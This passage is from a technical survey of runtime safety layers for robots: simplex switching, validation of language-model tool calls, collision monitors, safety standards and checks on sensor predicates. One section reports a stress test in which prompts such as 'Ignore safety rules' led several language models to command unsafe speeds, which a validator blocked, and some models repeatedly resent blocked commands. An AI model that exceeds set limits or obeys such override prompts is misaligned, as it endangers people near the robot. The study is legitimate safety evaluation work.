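The switching rule in step 3 is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the robot breaks no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the robot's state admissible indefinitely. A robot that drives towards a wall at 0.8 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 32 centimetres to stop. At 20 centimetres from the wall, its state is admissible because it has touched nothing, but no controller can prevent the collision. The module has to switch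 while the robot is still more than 32 centimetres away, and earlier still because it checks only at intervals.

Switching early makes the robot spend more time under its cautious controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this time for mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers. Each can recover from different situations, so the untrusted controller can go further before the system switches away from it. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

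### SOTER: switching in time

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned the pattern into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies the two controllers, a checking interval Δ and two sets of states. The "safe" set contains states from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The "safer" set is a smaller one inside it. SOTER's compiler then generates the decision module and code that can run on ROS. At every interval, the module applies two rules:

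- If the untrusted controller is in charge, and any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ, switch to the trusted controller.
- If the trusted controller is in charge and the robot is in the safer set, switch back.

The module looks ahead two intervals because up to one interval can pass before the next check, and up to one more before the trusted controller runs. With Δ = 0.1 seconds and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the module has to switch 48 centimetres from the wall, the same distance as in the stopping example for behavior trees.

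The phrase "any possible commands" makes the rule stricter than it first appears. If the same robot is moving at only 0.4 metres per second, it needs 16 centimetres to stop at constant speed, 8 for the two intervals and 8 for braking. But the untrusted controller might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during those intervals, which raises the distance to 28 centimetres. The proof that the robot stays in the safe set assumes only a known range of outputs from the untrusted controller, so an engineer can replace that controller's code with a neural network without repeating the proof.

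SOTER was tested on a drone whose standard flight controller sometimes overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. That controller averaged 10 seconds on a short course, the trusted one 24, and the two together under SOTER 14.

Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A trusted controller took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. If the two counts do not overlap, about a quarter of these dangerous situations ended in a crash. In all 34 crashes the decision module had switched, but the trusted controller did not run soon enough for the drone to recover. The proof is correct, but it assumes that every program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the experiment did not guarantee. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent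 such crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

SOTER's battery module is a useful model for a precondition because it derives its threshold from measurable quantities. The drone has to land when

b − c < L

where b is the current charge, c is the most the drone can use in 2Δ, and L is the charge it needs to land from the greatest height it reaches. If landing takes 12% and the drone can use at most 3% in 2Δ (illustrative values), it lands when the charge falls below 15%. The mission software regains control only above 85%.

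Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, rebuilt the framework so that the same safety code can work with different robot platforms, starting with ROS. Their decision module looks ahead over the next few waypoints of the plan. In one simulation, two small wheeled robots made deliveries on a grid, and the module watched for three dangers:

| Danger | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Both robots are heading for the same destination | one robot waits until the other has finished |
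| The plan leaves the permitted area | the robot skips to its next destination |
| The charge is too low for the next waypoints | the robot drives to its charging station |

When several dangers arise together, the module can run only one fallback, so the researchers ranked the dangers by hand, in the order of the table. As a result, a robot with a low battery could wait for the other robot when it should drive to the charger. The researchers call for a systematic way to combine such decisions.

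### ROSClaw's check on every tool call

ROSClaw, the link between language models and ROS 2 from the first section, has no trusted controller. It allows or blocks each of the model's tool calls, and it has a separate emergency stop. Cardenas and colleagues attach the check to a hook, a point at which the agent software has to call ROSClaw's code before it runs a tool. A call then goes through these steps:

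1. ROSClaw writes the proposed call to a log.
2. The validator checks whether the call uses a permitted interface, and compares any direct velocity command with the speed limits.
3. If the call passes, ROSClaw sends it to the robot.
4. If it does not, the model receives a structured reason and has to plan again.

Because logging comes first, the log also contains calls that never reached the robot. It therefore shows engineers how often a model issued forbidden calls, which a record of the robot's movements would not.

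The allowlist, a list of permitted interfaces, prevents actions that a speed limit would not, such as publishing on a different velocity topic, calling an unreviewed service or changing a parameter. For the small wheeled TurtleBot3, it contained velocity commands, Nav2's NavigateToPose action and sensor reads. The researchers disabled all services and parameter changes. ROSClaw still shows the model every interface it discovers on the robot, but the model can use only those on the allowlist.

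Returning a reason for blocking a command helps only if the model acts on it. Some models kept sending the same blocked command, which accounted for 19% of failed tasks overall (4% for Claude and 31% for Llama). ROSClaw had no limit on such repeats, but a planned one would trigger a fallback or an emergency stop.

The emergency stop works independently of the model. This is necessary because the models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn on average, and a robot moving at the limit of 1 metre per second covers up to 2.3 metres in that time.

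For the kitchen robot, the main gap is that the tested validator did not check the arm. NavigateToPose is on the allowlist, so the validator would accept a request to drive with the arm extended. The speed limit would not apply either, because Nav2 produces the velocity commands itself. Cardenas and colleagues designed the validator so that engineers can add preconditions, but their experiments covered only speed limits and the allowlist. They describe its guarantees as "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates" and leave collision avoidance and workspace limits to other layers.

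Later systems check more. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a tool layer for robot arms that first checks the form of each call and then tests preconditions that depend on the current scene. SafeGate, from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), checks the whole plan before the robot executes it.

### How often four models proposed a forbidden action

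Cardenas and colleagues used the log to compare four language models on three robots: the TurtleBot3, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. All models received the same instructions, tools and limits. The researchers gave them ten provocative requests, such as "Go as fast as you can" and "Ignore safety rules", and counted the trials in which the validator blocked at least one call. They ran 100 trials per model on the TurtleBot3 and 50 on each of the other two robots.

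| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Typical excess on the TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.57 times |

The last column is the median over the trials in which a model's commanded speed was too high. On the TurtleBot3, Llama's rate was 4.8 times that of GPT-5.2. Among the three commercial models, the highest rate was 3.4 times the lowest, so one weak model does not explain the whole spread. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance.

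The rates were higher on the more complex robots, whose gaits and arm services give a model more ways to leave the permitted set, so a blocked call is not always dangerous. The rates also do not predict behavior under ordinary requests, because these requests encouraged rule-breaking.

The validator stopped every forbidden call, but the researchers used the validator's own decisions to identify which calls were forbidden. A dangerous call that broke none of its rules, such as driving with an extended arm, would therefore have counted as harmless. The result does show that the speed limit held equally well for the most and the least careful model.

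Newer models have appeared since this study, so its rates no longer describe the best available. The check does not depend on the model, and *APEXA* (2026) provides some evidence for this with more recent models. APEXA lets language models operate the motors of an X-ray research facility. Ordinary code on the motor server applies five checks to each command, including travel limits, speed and the size of the movement. The paper reports 0 failures in 200 trials of these checks, with four models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

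### Stating the limits in the prompt

The same study tested whether it helps to tell the model its limits. For comparison, the researchers used ROSA, an earlier link between language models and ROS from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both systems ran GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3 and enforced the same limits in code. Only what the model could read about those limits varied:

| System | Limits visible to the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Trials with a blocked call |
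|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | no | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | no | 73.0% | 22% |

Stating the limits to the model reduced forbidden proposals in both systems, but even in the best case the model proposed a forbidden action in 9 of 100 trials.

The size of the effect is less certain. With 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval around ROSClaw's 9% runs from about 5% to 16%, so the difference between 9% and 12% may be due to chance. ROSA's drop from 22% to 14% is larger, but the researchers added both the speed limits and the list of permitted interfaces to its instructions, and either could have helped. Cardenas and colleagues attribute ROSClaw's remaining advantage to its design, including how it describes the robot's tools and explains rejections.

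### Nav2's Collision Monitor

A check on commands can't react when no command arrives. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes another layer between agents and robots, points out that such checks miss stalled programs and broken network connections. If the connection fails after a "drive forward" command, the check has no new command to block. PhyAgentOS therefore relies on the robot's own safeguards as the innermost layer, such as a watchdog that detects when a program has stopped responding.

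Nav2's Collision Monitor is a widely available safeguard of this kind for mobile robots. As the first section described, it reads the sensors directly and slows or stops the base. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* explains that it filters the velocity commands from the path follower, so it does not matter which planner chose the destination. The engineer draws zones around the robot and gives each a type:

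- A stop zone halts the robot while enough obstacle points lie inside it.
- A slowdown zone reduces the speed by a set percentage. In the tutorial from Nav2, more than three points cut it to 30%.
- An approach zone keeps the robot a set time away from a collision. If that time is 2 seconds and an obstacle is 1.2 metres ahead, the robot may drive at 0.6 metres per second.

If several zones are triggered at once, the most restrictive one applies. Zones can also change with speed, so a fast robot can have a longer stop zone than a slow one.

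Processing a laser scan takes about 5 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 4 millimetres. Dense three-dimensional data can take about 20 milliseconds. Both are much faster than a language model's reply. However, the monitor checks only the commands that pass through it. If a language model can publish velocities, as in ROSClaw, the engineer has to route those through the monitor as well.

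The node imitates the logic of safety-certified laser scanners and controllers. *Collision Monitor for Emergency-Stopping*, the post that announced the node, offers it to people who do not want to spend $10,000 on such equipment. However, the node shares its processor with other programs, so a delay like the one in SOTER's simulated crashes is possible.

### Safety-rated controllers

Certified equipment has to meet requirements about its own failures as well as its logic. The general standard for machines, ISO 13849-1, covers the hardware and software of safety functions, such as stopping a machine when somebody opens a guard door. ISO (2023) sorts safety functions into five performance levels, a to e, by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

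No test of a finished robot could demonstrate that, because it would take about three million hours of operation without a failure, or some 340 years, to support the claim with 95% confidence. Engineers instead estimate the level from the system's structure, the reliability of its parts, its ability to detect faults, and the risk that one cause disables several parts at once. The standard also sorts structures into five categories. In Category 3, for example, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels. ROSClaw's perfect record over a few hundred trials is a different kind of evidence, because it does not cover failures of the computer running the validator.

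ISO 10218 applies these principles to industrial robots. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the British edition of its first part, lists functions such as emergency stops, speed monitoring, force limits and keeping a distance from people. The list includes the start interlock, a certified precondition that prevents the robot from starting until a condition holds, such as the guard door being closed. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, a page by the safety sensor manufacturer SICK, the previous edition often required level d for everything, while the new one sets a level for each function according to its risk.

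The kitchen robot falls outside ISO 10218. The standard's second part, which covers complete robot applications, excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). It also excludes the hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform, so even in a factory an engineer would have to derive the rule "arm folded before driving" from a risk assessment or another standard.

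### A safety rule on two small computers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, tried to bring camera-based safety checks closer to these standards on inexpensive hardware. They use a language model only while designing the system. The model reads the text of ISO 13849-1 and helps to turn it into a predicate, which engineers then have to verify. No language model is involved when the robot runs. The predicate for keeping a robot away from people is

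d ≥ v · T + m

where d is the current distance to the person, v is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, and T is the time from camera image to stop signal. The margin m stands for the braking distance, for example 1.5 times the robot's maximum. If a person comes too close, the robot stops. In a zone further out, it slows down.

Two identical small computers process the camera images independently. They exchange regular signals and measure each other's supply voltage to detect whether the other has failed. Each computer also triggers an emergency stop if its own processing takes too long. Each keeps only the newest image, because a decision based on an old one could come too late.

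Over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes, the response took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and 57.66 at worst. This worst case is the longest time the researchers observed, and a longer one could still occur. They also caused four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Regular signal stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
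| Sensor fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

During the 40 seconds one computer takes to restart, the other continues to protect people but has no backup. The second computer also does not protect against every fault, because two computers running the same detection network may both overlook the same person. The evaluation focused on response time rather than on how often the network misses people.

The predicate itself deserves a second look, because T does not include the time the robot needs to brake. Suppose a mobile robot drives at 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.8 seconds and 0.32 metres to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. With the slowest measured response, the predicate requires

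2.4 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.32 ≈ 0.62 metres.

The person walks another 1.28 metres while the robot brakes, so the two need about 1.74 metres between them. This robot would need a much larger margin. Redundant hardware would evaluate a distance that is too short just as reliably as the correct one, so an engineer has to check any predicate that a language model helped to write. Huang, Zhang and colleagues present the design as a practical route towards Category 3 and performance level d, but do not claim certification.

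### What the layer can measure

The layers in this section work best with quantities that a sensor measures directly. A laser scanner measures distance, wheel encoders measure speed, and a switch detects whether a door is closed. "Arm folded" also qualifies, since software can compute it from the joint angles. Engineers can state how accurate these sensors are and what happens when one fails.

Neither the Collision Monitor nor ROSClaw's validator checks whether the cup in the gripper is hot. The Collision Monitor receives the same laser points from a person whether the robot is carrying cold water or boiling tea, and the validator compares the same speed with the same limit. An engineer who anticipated hot cups could add a temperature sensor to the gripper, but the next hazard may be a knife or a glass filled to the brim. ISO 10218-2 does not help here either, since it excludes loads that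 are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acids.

Cameras and neural networks can detect some of these situations, though much less reliably. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested software on a larger computer for two such tasks, spotting unusual objects and spotting dangerous behavior. The score was the probability that the software rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behavior, and on one object dataset the software scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. If a condition such as "the cup is not hot" depended on a detector of that quality, it would block many harmless calls or let many dangerous ones through.

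## How a condition gets its truth value

Condition nodes, monitors and safety executives all act on a true or false value. Other code has to compute that value from sensor readings, and if it computes the wrong value, the check is wrong too.

In a false pass, the code reports that a condition holds when it does not, and the skill starts. In a false stop, the code reports that the condition does not hold when it does, and the robot waits unnecessarily. For a safety condition, false passes are the dangerous error, but false stops also matter because people tend to switch off a check that keeps interrupting them.

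### From joint angles to "arm stowed"

Encoders in the arm measure the angle of each joint, and a driver program publishes the angles many times a second. The predicate compares them with the stored angles of the stowed pose. "Arm stowed" is true if, for every joint i,

|qᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε

where qᵢ is the measured angle, sᵢ is the stored angle and ε is the tolerance.

The numbers here are illustrative. If the extended arm is 0.9 metres long and ε is 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), an error at the shoulder moves the hand by at most 4.5 centimetres. A tolerance of 0.3 radians would allow up to 27 centimetres, enough to catch a door frame. If the tolerance were 0.005 radians, the arm might never settle within it, and the robot would not drive.

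Even this simple comparison can fail if a joint can turn without limit, because its reading may be 3.13 radians in one position and −3.13 in almost the same one. The real difference is about 0.02 radians, but plain subtraction gives 6.26, so the check stops the robot from driving even though its arm is properly stowed.

The code also has to check the age of the joint data, just as it does for entries on a behavior tree's blackboard. With an age limit of 0.1 seconds, a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second can travel 2.5 centimetres before the check detects that the data has stopped. A limit shorter than the normal gap between messages would cause constant false stops.

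### Flicker near the threshold

While the base drives over an uneven floor, the arm shakes a little. If its largest joint error is close to the tolerance, the answer can change from one reading to the next:

| Largest joint error (radians) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.05 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
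| Two thresholds, 0.03 and 0.06 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

With one threshold, a reactive sequence would stop the drive at the fifth reading, restart it at the sixth and stop it again at the seventh. The last row uses hysteresis, meaning that the threshold for changing to "yes" is stricter than the one for changing back to "no". The answer becomes "yes" at 0.03 radians or less and returns to "no" only above 0.06.

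The looser threshold, 0.06, must be safe by itself, because the arm may stay just inside it for the whole drive. The engineer therefore derives it from the space the robot needs and sets the stricter threshold below it. SOTER's battery module has a similar gap between the charge at which the drone lands and the charge at which it resumes its mission.

Another fix is to wait for several identical readings in a row, but this also delays the response to a real violation. At ten readings a second, waiting for three adds 0.2 seconds, in which a robot driving at 0.8 metres per second covers 16 centimetres. It is safer to require several readings for a "yes" but act on the first "no".

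### "No person near"

Robots commonly use a learned detector to check whether a person is nearby, because no encoder measures this. The detector is a neural network that draws boxes around objects in a camera image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The code keeps the boxes labelled "person" that score above a threshold, such as 0.5, and looks up their distance in a depth image. If none is within two metres, it reports "no person near".

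This condition is true when the detector finds nobody. It passes falsely if the detector misses someone, a person is outside the camera's view, or something covers the lens. The code should therefore also require a recent, usable image of the area the robot is about to enter.

Lowering the score threshold to 0.3 keeps more uncertain detections. The robot then misses fewer people but stops more often for coats on hooks. No threshold removes both errors if some coats score higher than some people.

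### How many unsafe starts to expect

A short formula connects these errors to what happens on the robot:

expected unsafe starts = N × q × f

N is the number of skill calls checked, q is the share of those calls in which the condition is false, and f is the false-pass rate, the share of false-condition calls that pass the check.

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 navigate calls a year. A person is too close in 2% of them, and the detector misses 5% of these cases. The robot then makes 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 unsafe starts a year. If the detector also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,800 calls, it causes 98 false stops a year.

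The planner affects q. One that calls navigate near people five times as often would cause 50 unsafe starts with the same detector. With a false-pass rate of 0.01%, which may be realistic for a check on joint angles, that planner would cause only one unsafe start in ten years. The choice of planner is therefore unimportant only if the check's false-pass rate is very low.

A second check can reduce missed detections. Suppose it misses 10% of the dangerous cases and raises false alarms in 2% of the harmless ones, and the robot drives only if both checks report that nobody is near. If the first check misses 5% of the dangerous cases and the two checks' errors are independent, both miss the person in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of those cases.

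But two checks that use the same images often fail together. Suppose that in 3% of the dangerous cases the person is hidden behind a table, so both checks are certain to miss them, and that the errors are independent in the remaining cases. The combined false-pass rate is then about 3.1%:

| Check | Unsafe starts a year | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 10 | 98 |
| Both, with independent errors | 1 | 292 |
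| Both, with 3% shared misses | 6 | 292 |

A sensor in a different place could bring the number below six because it might see behind the table, but a third and a fourth check on the same images could not.

### Comparing a camera with a lidar

Baumeister and colleagues combined a camera and a lidar on a six-rotor drone that had to detect people near its landing site. Mannequins stood in for the people. A learned detector searched the camera images about three times a second. A conventional image-processing program searched the lidar's depth images about 20 times a second for blobs, compact shapes that stand out from their surroundings.

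Through their RTLola adapter, the detector's software calls a monitor as a ROS service:

1. The software sends the monitor each box that the detector has drawn around a supposed person.
2. The monitor converts the positions of recent blobs from the depth image to the camera image.
3. If a blob from the last 200 milliseconds lies inside the box, the monitor confirms the detection. Otherwise it rejects it.
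4. The ground station displays confirmed boxes in cyan and rejected ones in pink.

At 20 searches a second, the 200-millisecond window covers about four searches of the depth image. In one published image the monitor confirms two correct detections, and in another it rejects a false one. Baumeister and colleagues give no error rates for the comparison.

This arrangement reduces false stops, but it can't find a person the camera's detector has missed, because the monitor examines only existing boxes. It can also add false passes, because the monitor rejects a correct detection if the other program finds no blob there. The conversion between the two images may also cause false passes, because it is accurate only within a certain range of altitudes.

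In the illustrative example, a robot that stopped only when both checks reported a person would make 2 false stops a year but 29 unsafe starts. To protect people, the aircraft should land only if neither sensor finds anybody.

### When the answer is unknown

A condition's truth value is sometimes unknown because the data is too old, the object is out of view, or the detector's score is close to the threshold. A condition node returns only success or failure, so the engineer has to decide in advance which one it should return in these cases.

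A precondition that evaluates to "unknown" should normally block the skill, because a robot that has not started can usually wait. But if the tree tests "person near?" and inverts the result, a program that returns failure for "unknown" lets the robot drive. The condition should instead be "area confirmed clear?", which fails when the program has no usable data.

Failure can also start another skill. In the stow-then-drive tree, a failed "arm stowed?" makes the robot fold its arm. If the joint data is missing, the robot would then move an arm whose position it can't measure. A separate condition prevents this:

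```
Reactive sequence
    Arm position known?       (condition)
    Fallback
        Arm stowed?           (condition)
        Stow arm              (skill)
    Navigate to the kitchen   (skill)
```

The planner also needs information about which condition failed. If the joint data is missing, the planner should wait or call for help rather than request "stow arm".

If a sensor's data becomes too old during a skill that the robot can't safely stop, such as a flight, the robot needs a fallback that works without that sensor.

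### A vision-language model as the checker

Many conditions, such as "the hole is free" or "the cup is not full to the brim", are hard to compute with hand-written code. A vision-language model can judge them because it takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models*, Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025) tested this at Lund University with partners from KTH and ABB. They used GPT-4o and a two-armed ABB YuMi robot.

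GPT-4o received images from the front and the side, the skills with their conditions, the behavior tree, and a scene graph listing relations between objects, such as "the blue object is on the table". Before the task, the model examined the whole tree for likely failures. During the task, it checked the preconditions before each skill and the postconditions afterwards. If a precondition did not hold, a planner extended the tree by backward chaining.

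The model could also propose a precondition that the engineers had left out. In one example, the robot had to put a blue object into a hole that already contained a red one. The "place" skill did not require the hole to be empty, so the model proposed "hole not occupied" and the planner added steps to clear the hole. The model could choose only from conditions already defined in the robot's software.

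The tasks were inserting a peg into a hole, sorting objects by colour and putting an object into a drawer. The researchers recorded 16 failure cases and ran each one ten times:

| When the model checked | Failures detected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the task | 31.25% | 31.25% |
| Only during the task | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The model raised no false alarms in ten failure-free runs of each task. In his thesis, *Towards Self-Reliant Robots*, Ahmad (2025) adds that tasks took 30% longer with checks only during the task than with both kinds of check, because the robot had to repeat skills.

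A perfect score on 16 cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Running a recorded case ten times shows that the model answers consistently, but it adds no new situations. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that misses up to 17% of failures.

Ordinary code also supplied much of the information GPT-4o used, through a scene graph that it updates 15 times a second. The code decides many relations in the graph by thresholds. For example, one object is "on" another if its lower side is within a fixed distance above the other's upper side. GPT-4o still reached 95% without images, because the scene graph contained most of what it needed. It reached 91.25% without the scene graph. Images mattered more in an earlier simulation, in which the model had to identify an obstacle as too large to grasp. According to Ahmad, success in that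 simulation fell from 100% to 30% without images.

Neither publication states how long a query takes, although Ahmad lists the "non-trivial" delay among the system's limitations. The system also gives no confidence scores. It does not yet monitor invariants, so it would miss an arm that unfolds while the robot is driving.

### Models that can answer "unknown"

A model that must answer yes or no will do so even about things it can't see. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, therefore allow a third answer, "null". They do not rely on the model to give "true" and "false" equal probability when an object is hidden, because such models mostly learn from images that contain the answer.

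The software reads the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigns to the three answers. If "null" is the most likely, the robot keeps its previous belief about the condition. Otherwise, the software combines the new probability with the previous belief to reduce the effect of a single odd answer, because the model's answers can change sharply from one image to the next. Two 80% answers in a row raise a belief of 50% to 94%. If both images contain the same misleading reflection, the belief still rises, even though the second image adds little evidence.

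The planner then looks for a plan that works in all the likely situations. In simulated homes, it completed more tasks than a planner that accepted the model's true-or-false answers:

| Tasks | True-or-false answers | Probabilities and "null" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 0% | 66.7% |

In one task, a bowl was inside a closed cabinet. The new planner opened the cabinet first, which was the right step whether or not the bowl was there. The gain comes from the whole method, so it does not show how much the "null" answer contributed.

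A check on a single skill can't hedge like this, because it has to either let the skill start or block it, but it can still compare the probability to a threshold. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) describes a robot that is 60% sure the top shelf is clear and 95% sure the bottom one is. A check that required 90% would let the robot place the milk only on the bottom shelf.

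Such a limit is meaningful only if the model is right about as often as its probabilities suggest. Azran and Keren therefore correct GPT-4.1's probabilities using images with known answers. Planning for several likely states instead of the single most likely one raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% in a block-stacking task and from 70.7% to 80.0% in a grocery task. Their method assumes that errors about different conditions are independent, an assumption they consider "likely violated in practice".

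The robot can also check a condition again from a new view. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model answers five differently worded questions about each precondition, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?". If the answers disagree, or the model judges the view insufficient, the model suggests a direction and the robot moves its camera there. The new view is a better second check than the repeated questions, which all use the same image and so can reveal sensitivity to wording but not an object that is out of sight.

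Across 100 household trials with a real robot, this system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 76% for a similar system that used a vision-language model but did not look for better views. When the robot reaches its limit on views, the software returns the latest majority vote, even if the answers still disagree. A safety check should instead treat that case as "unknown" and block the skill.

### How often the models are wrong

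Task success does not measure the false-pass rate, because a robot can recover from some errors and others don't affect the task. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) evaluated models' answers directly in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. They asked three open-weight models to classify 34,912 moments from recorded robot drives as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from measured distances. For the TIAGo robot, for example, an obstacle closer than 35 centimetres counted as unsafe.

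The best accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 71.6% for a program that always answers "safe", because most of the drives were uneventful. No model in any configuration correctly classified more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe moments.

The share of dangerous moments that would pass a check may be lower than 99%, because a model may have labelled some of them "potentially unsafe", and a cautious robot would stop for that label too. Part of the error may also come from the prompt, which defined "unsafe" in words without giving the distances. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no training for this task, so larger ones may do better. But a laser scanner with a threshold measures the distance directly, so an engineer has no reason to use a model for this check.

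Training for the robot's own predicates helps a classifier judge them correctly. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) compares a separate predicate classifier with one that learns the predicates together with the skill. In one setting, the joint classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 82% for the separate one. About 12% of the separate classifier's "true" answers were wrong, compared with 3% for the joint one. If a "true" answer lets a skill start, these errors would allow it to start when its precondition doesn't hold.

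Errors also add up when a skill has several conditions. If each of three checks wrongly fails 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they block about 14% of the calls that should go ahead. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to invent and evaluate predicates, notes that a single wrong truth value can also make planning fail.

### When a model's judgment is worth its errors

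*Pre-VLA* (2026) reports an average decision time of 950 milliseconds for a learned check that runs before a robot's actions. A robot driving at 0.8 metres per second covers 76 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable before a drive starts but too long for a condition that the tree tests ten times a second. Azran and colleagues query the model once for each predicate, and these queries account for most of their system's running time. In a behavior tree, a separate program should therefore query the model and store the answer with the image's timestamp, so that the tree does not have to wait.

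The model can be used to check conditions for which the robot has no sensor. An engineer can write "no knife is sticking out of the box" and test it without building a knife detector. Questions to the model should be about something visible. In simulations by Oloo and colleagues, asking about concrete facts, such as whether the robot was holding the cup, worked better than asking whether an action was possible or had succeeded.

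However, the check is subject to the errors of a learned model. It may fail in poor light, with unfamiliar objects or after a change of wording, and nobody can derive its false-pass rate from a data sheet. It is safest as an additional condition. If the robot drives only when the joint angles are correct and the model also finds no knife, the model's mistakes can stop the robot unnecessarily but can't make it drive with the wrong joint angles. If the model replaced the joint-angle check, a false pass would let the robot start driving when it was unsafe.

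An engineer who relies on the model to check for a knife sticking out has to measure its false-pass rate, which is how often it passes a scene that it should reject. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, the engineer needs the model to reject all 299 of 299 independent test scenes in which a knife is sticking out. The scenes should come from the places where the robot works, and the engineer has to repeat the test whenever the model, the camera or the wording of the question changes.

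## How language-model planners use trees and monitors

A precondition protects the robot only if something tests it before the skill starts. A language-model planner can write preconditions into a behavior tree itself, or it can propose goals and missing conditions to a conventional planner that builds the tree. Engineers can also attach preconditions to the skills in advance, so that the model only chooses which skill to call.

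### The model writes the whole tree

Salfity and colleagues use a coding agent, a language model that can call tools and write programs, to turn an instruction into a behavior tree. A server on the robot publishes what they call a contract, which lists the skills and their parameters, the permitted control nodes and, optionally, templates for common patterns. One template makes the robot search several places in turn until it finds an object, then pick it up.

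The process has five steps:

1. A person types an instruction, such as "Search pantry, then fridge for bread".
2. The agent fetches the contract from the server.
3. It writes a tree and submits it.
4. A validation gate on the robot checks that the tree has the right format, uses only permitted control nodes, names only published skills and gives each parameter a value of the right type.
5. If the tree fails a check, the gate returns the specific error and the agent tries again, up to five times. Otherwise the robot runs the tree.

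The researchers tested two models on 110 tasks in a simulated home. Sonnet 4.6 is a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma4:31b is a smaller open model that runs on a local computer. The first 60 tasks tested different tree structures and the other 50 tested different wordings. Each cell gives the two results in that order:

| Model | Templates | Tree valid at first attempt | Task completed |
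|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% / 98% | 93% / 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% / 100% | 97% / 96% |
| Gemma4:31b | no | 85% / 92% | 50% / 50% |
| Gemma4:31b | yes | 90% / 90% | 83% / 82% |

Without templates, most of Gemma's trees were valid, but only half of its tasks succeeded. It did worst on searches, which need a fallback node to move on to the next place. When the robot had to search for an object and then put it on a table, Gemma completed none of the 12 tasks without templates and 58% with them.

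They also ran 14 tasks on a Husarion Panther, a wheeled robot that uses Nav2 and BehaviorTree.CPP. All the trees passed validation, though some needed a second attempt. Without templates, Sonnet completed every task and Gemma lost half a point for a small deviation. Both models scored slightly lower with templates. People judged success by watching the robot. The Panther had no manipulation skills, so these runs did not test any rule about an arm.

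### A valid tree can still break a precondition

The gate checks names, types and structure. This tree passes all of its checks:

```
Sequence
    Navigate to the pantry
    Pick up the bread
    Navigate to the desk
    Pick up the cup
```

A tree can use four existing skills with parameters of the right type and still send the robot to the desk with the bread in its gripper. Salfity and colleagues give this kind of mistake, grasping with a full hand, as their example of a runtime failure. Runtime failures were common. Without templates, Gemma failed 55 of the 110 tasks. The gate kept an invalid tree from running in only 5 of these. In 37 the tree ran and produced an error, and in 13 it ran to the end without reaching the goal.

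An omitted arm check may not cause a failure, because the simulation measured success by comparing the state of the world with the goal. A robot that scraped a door frame on its way to the right room would have passed.

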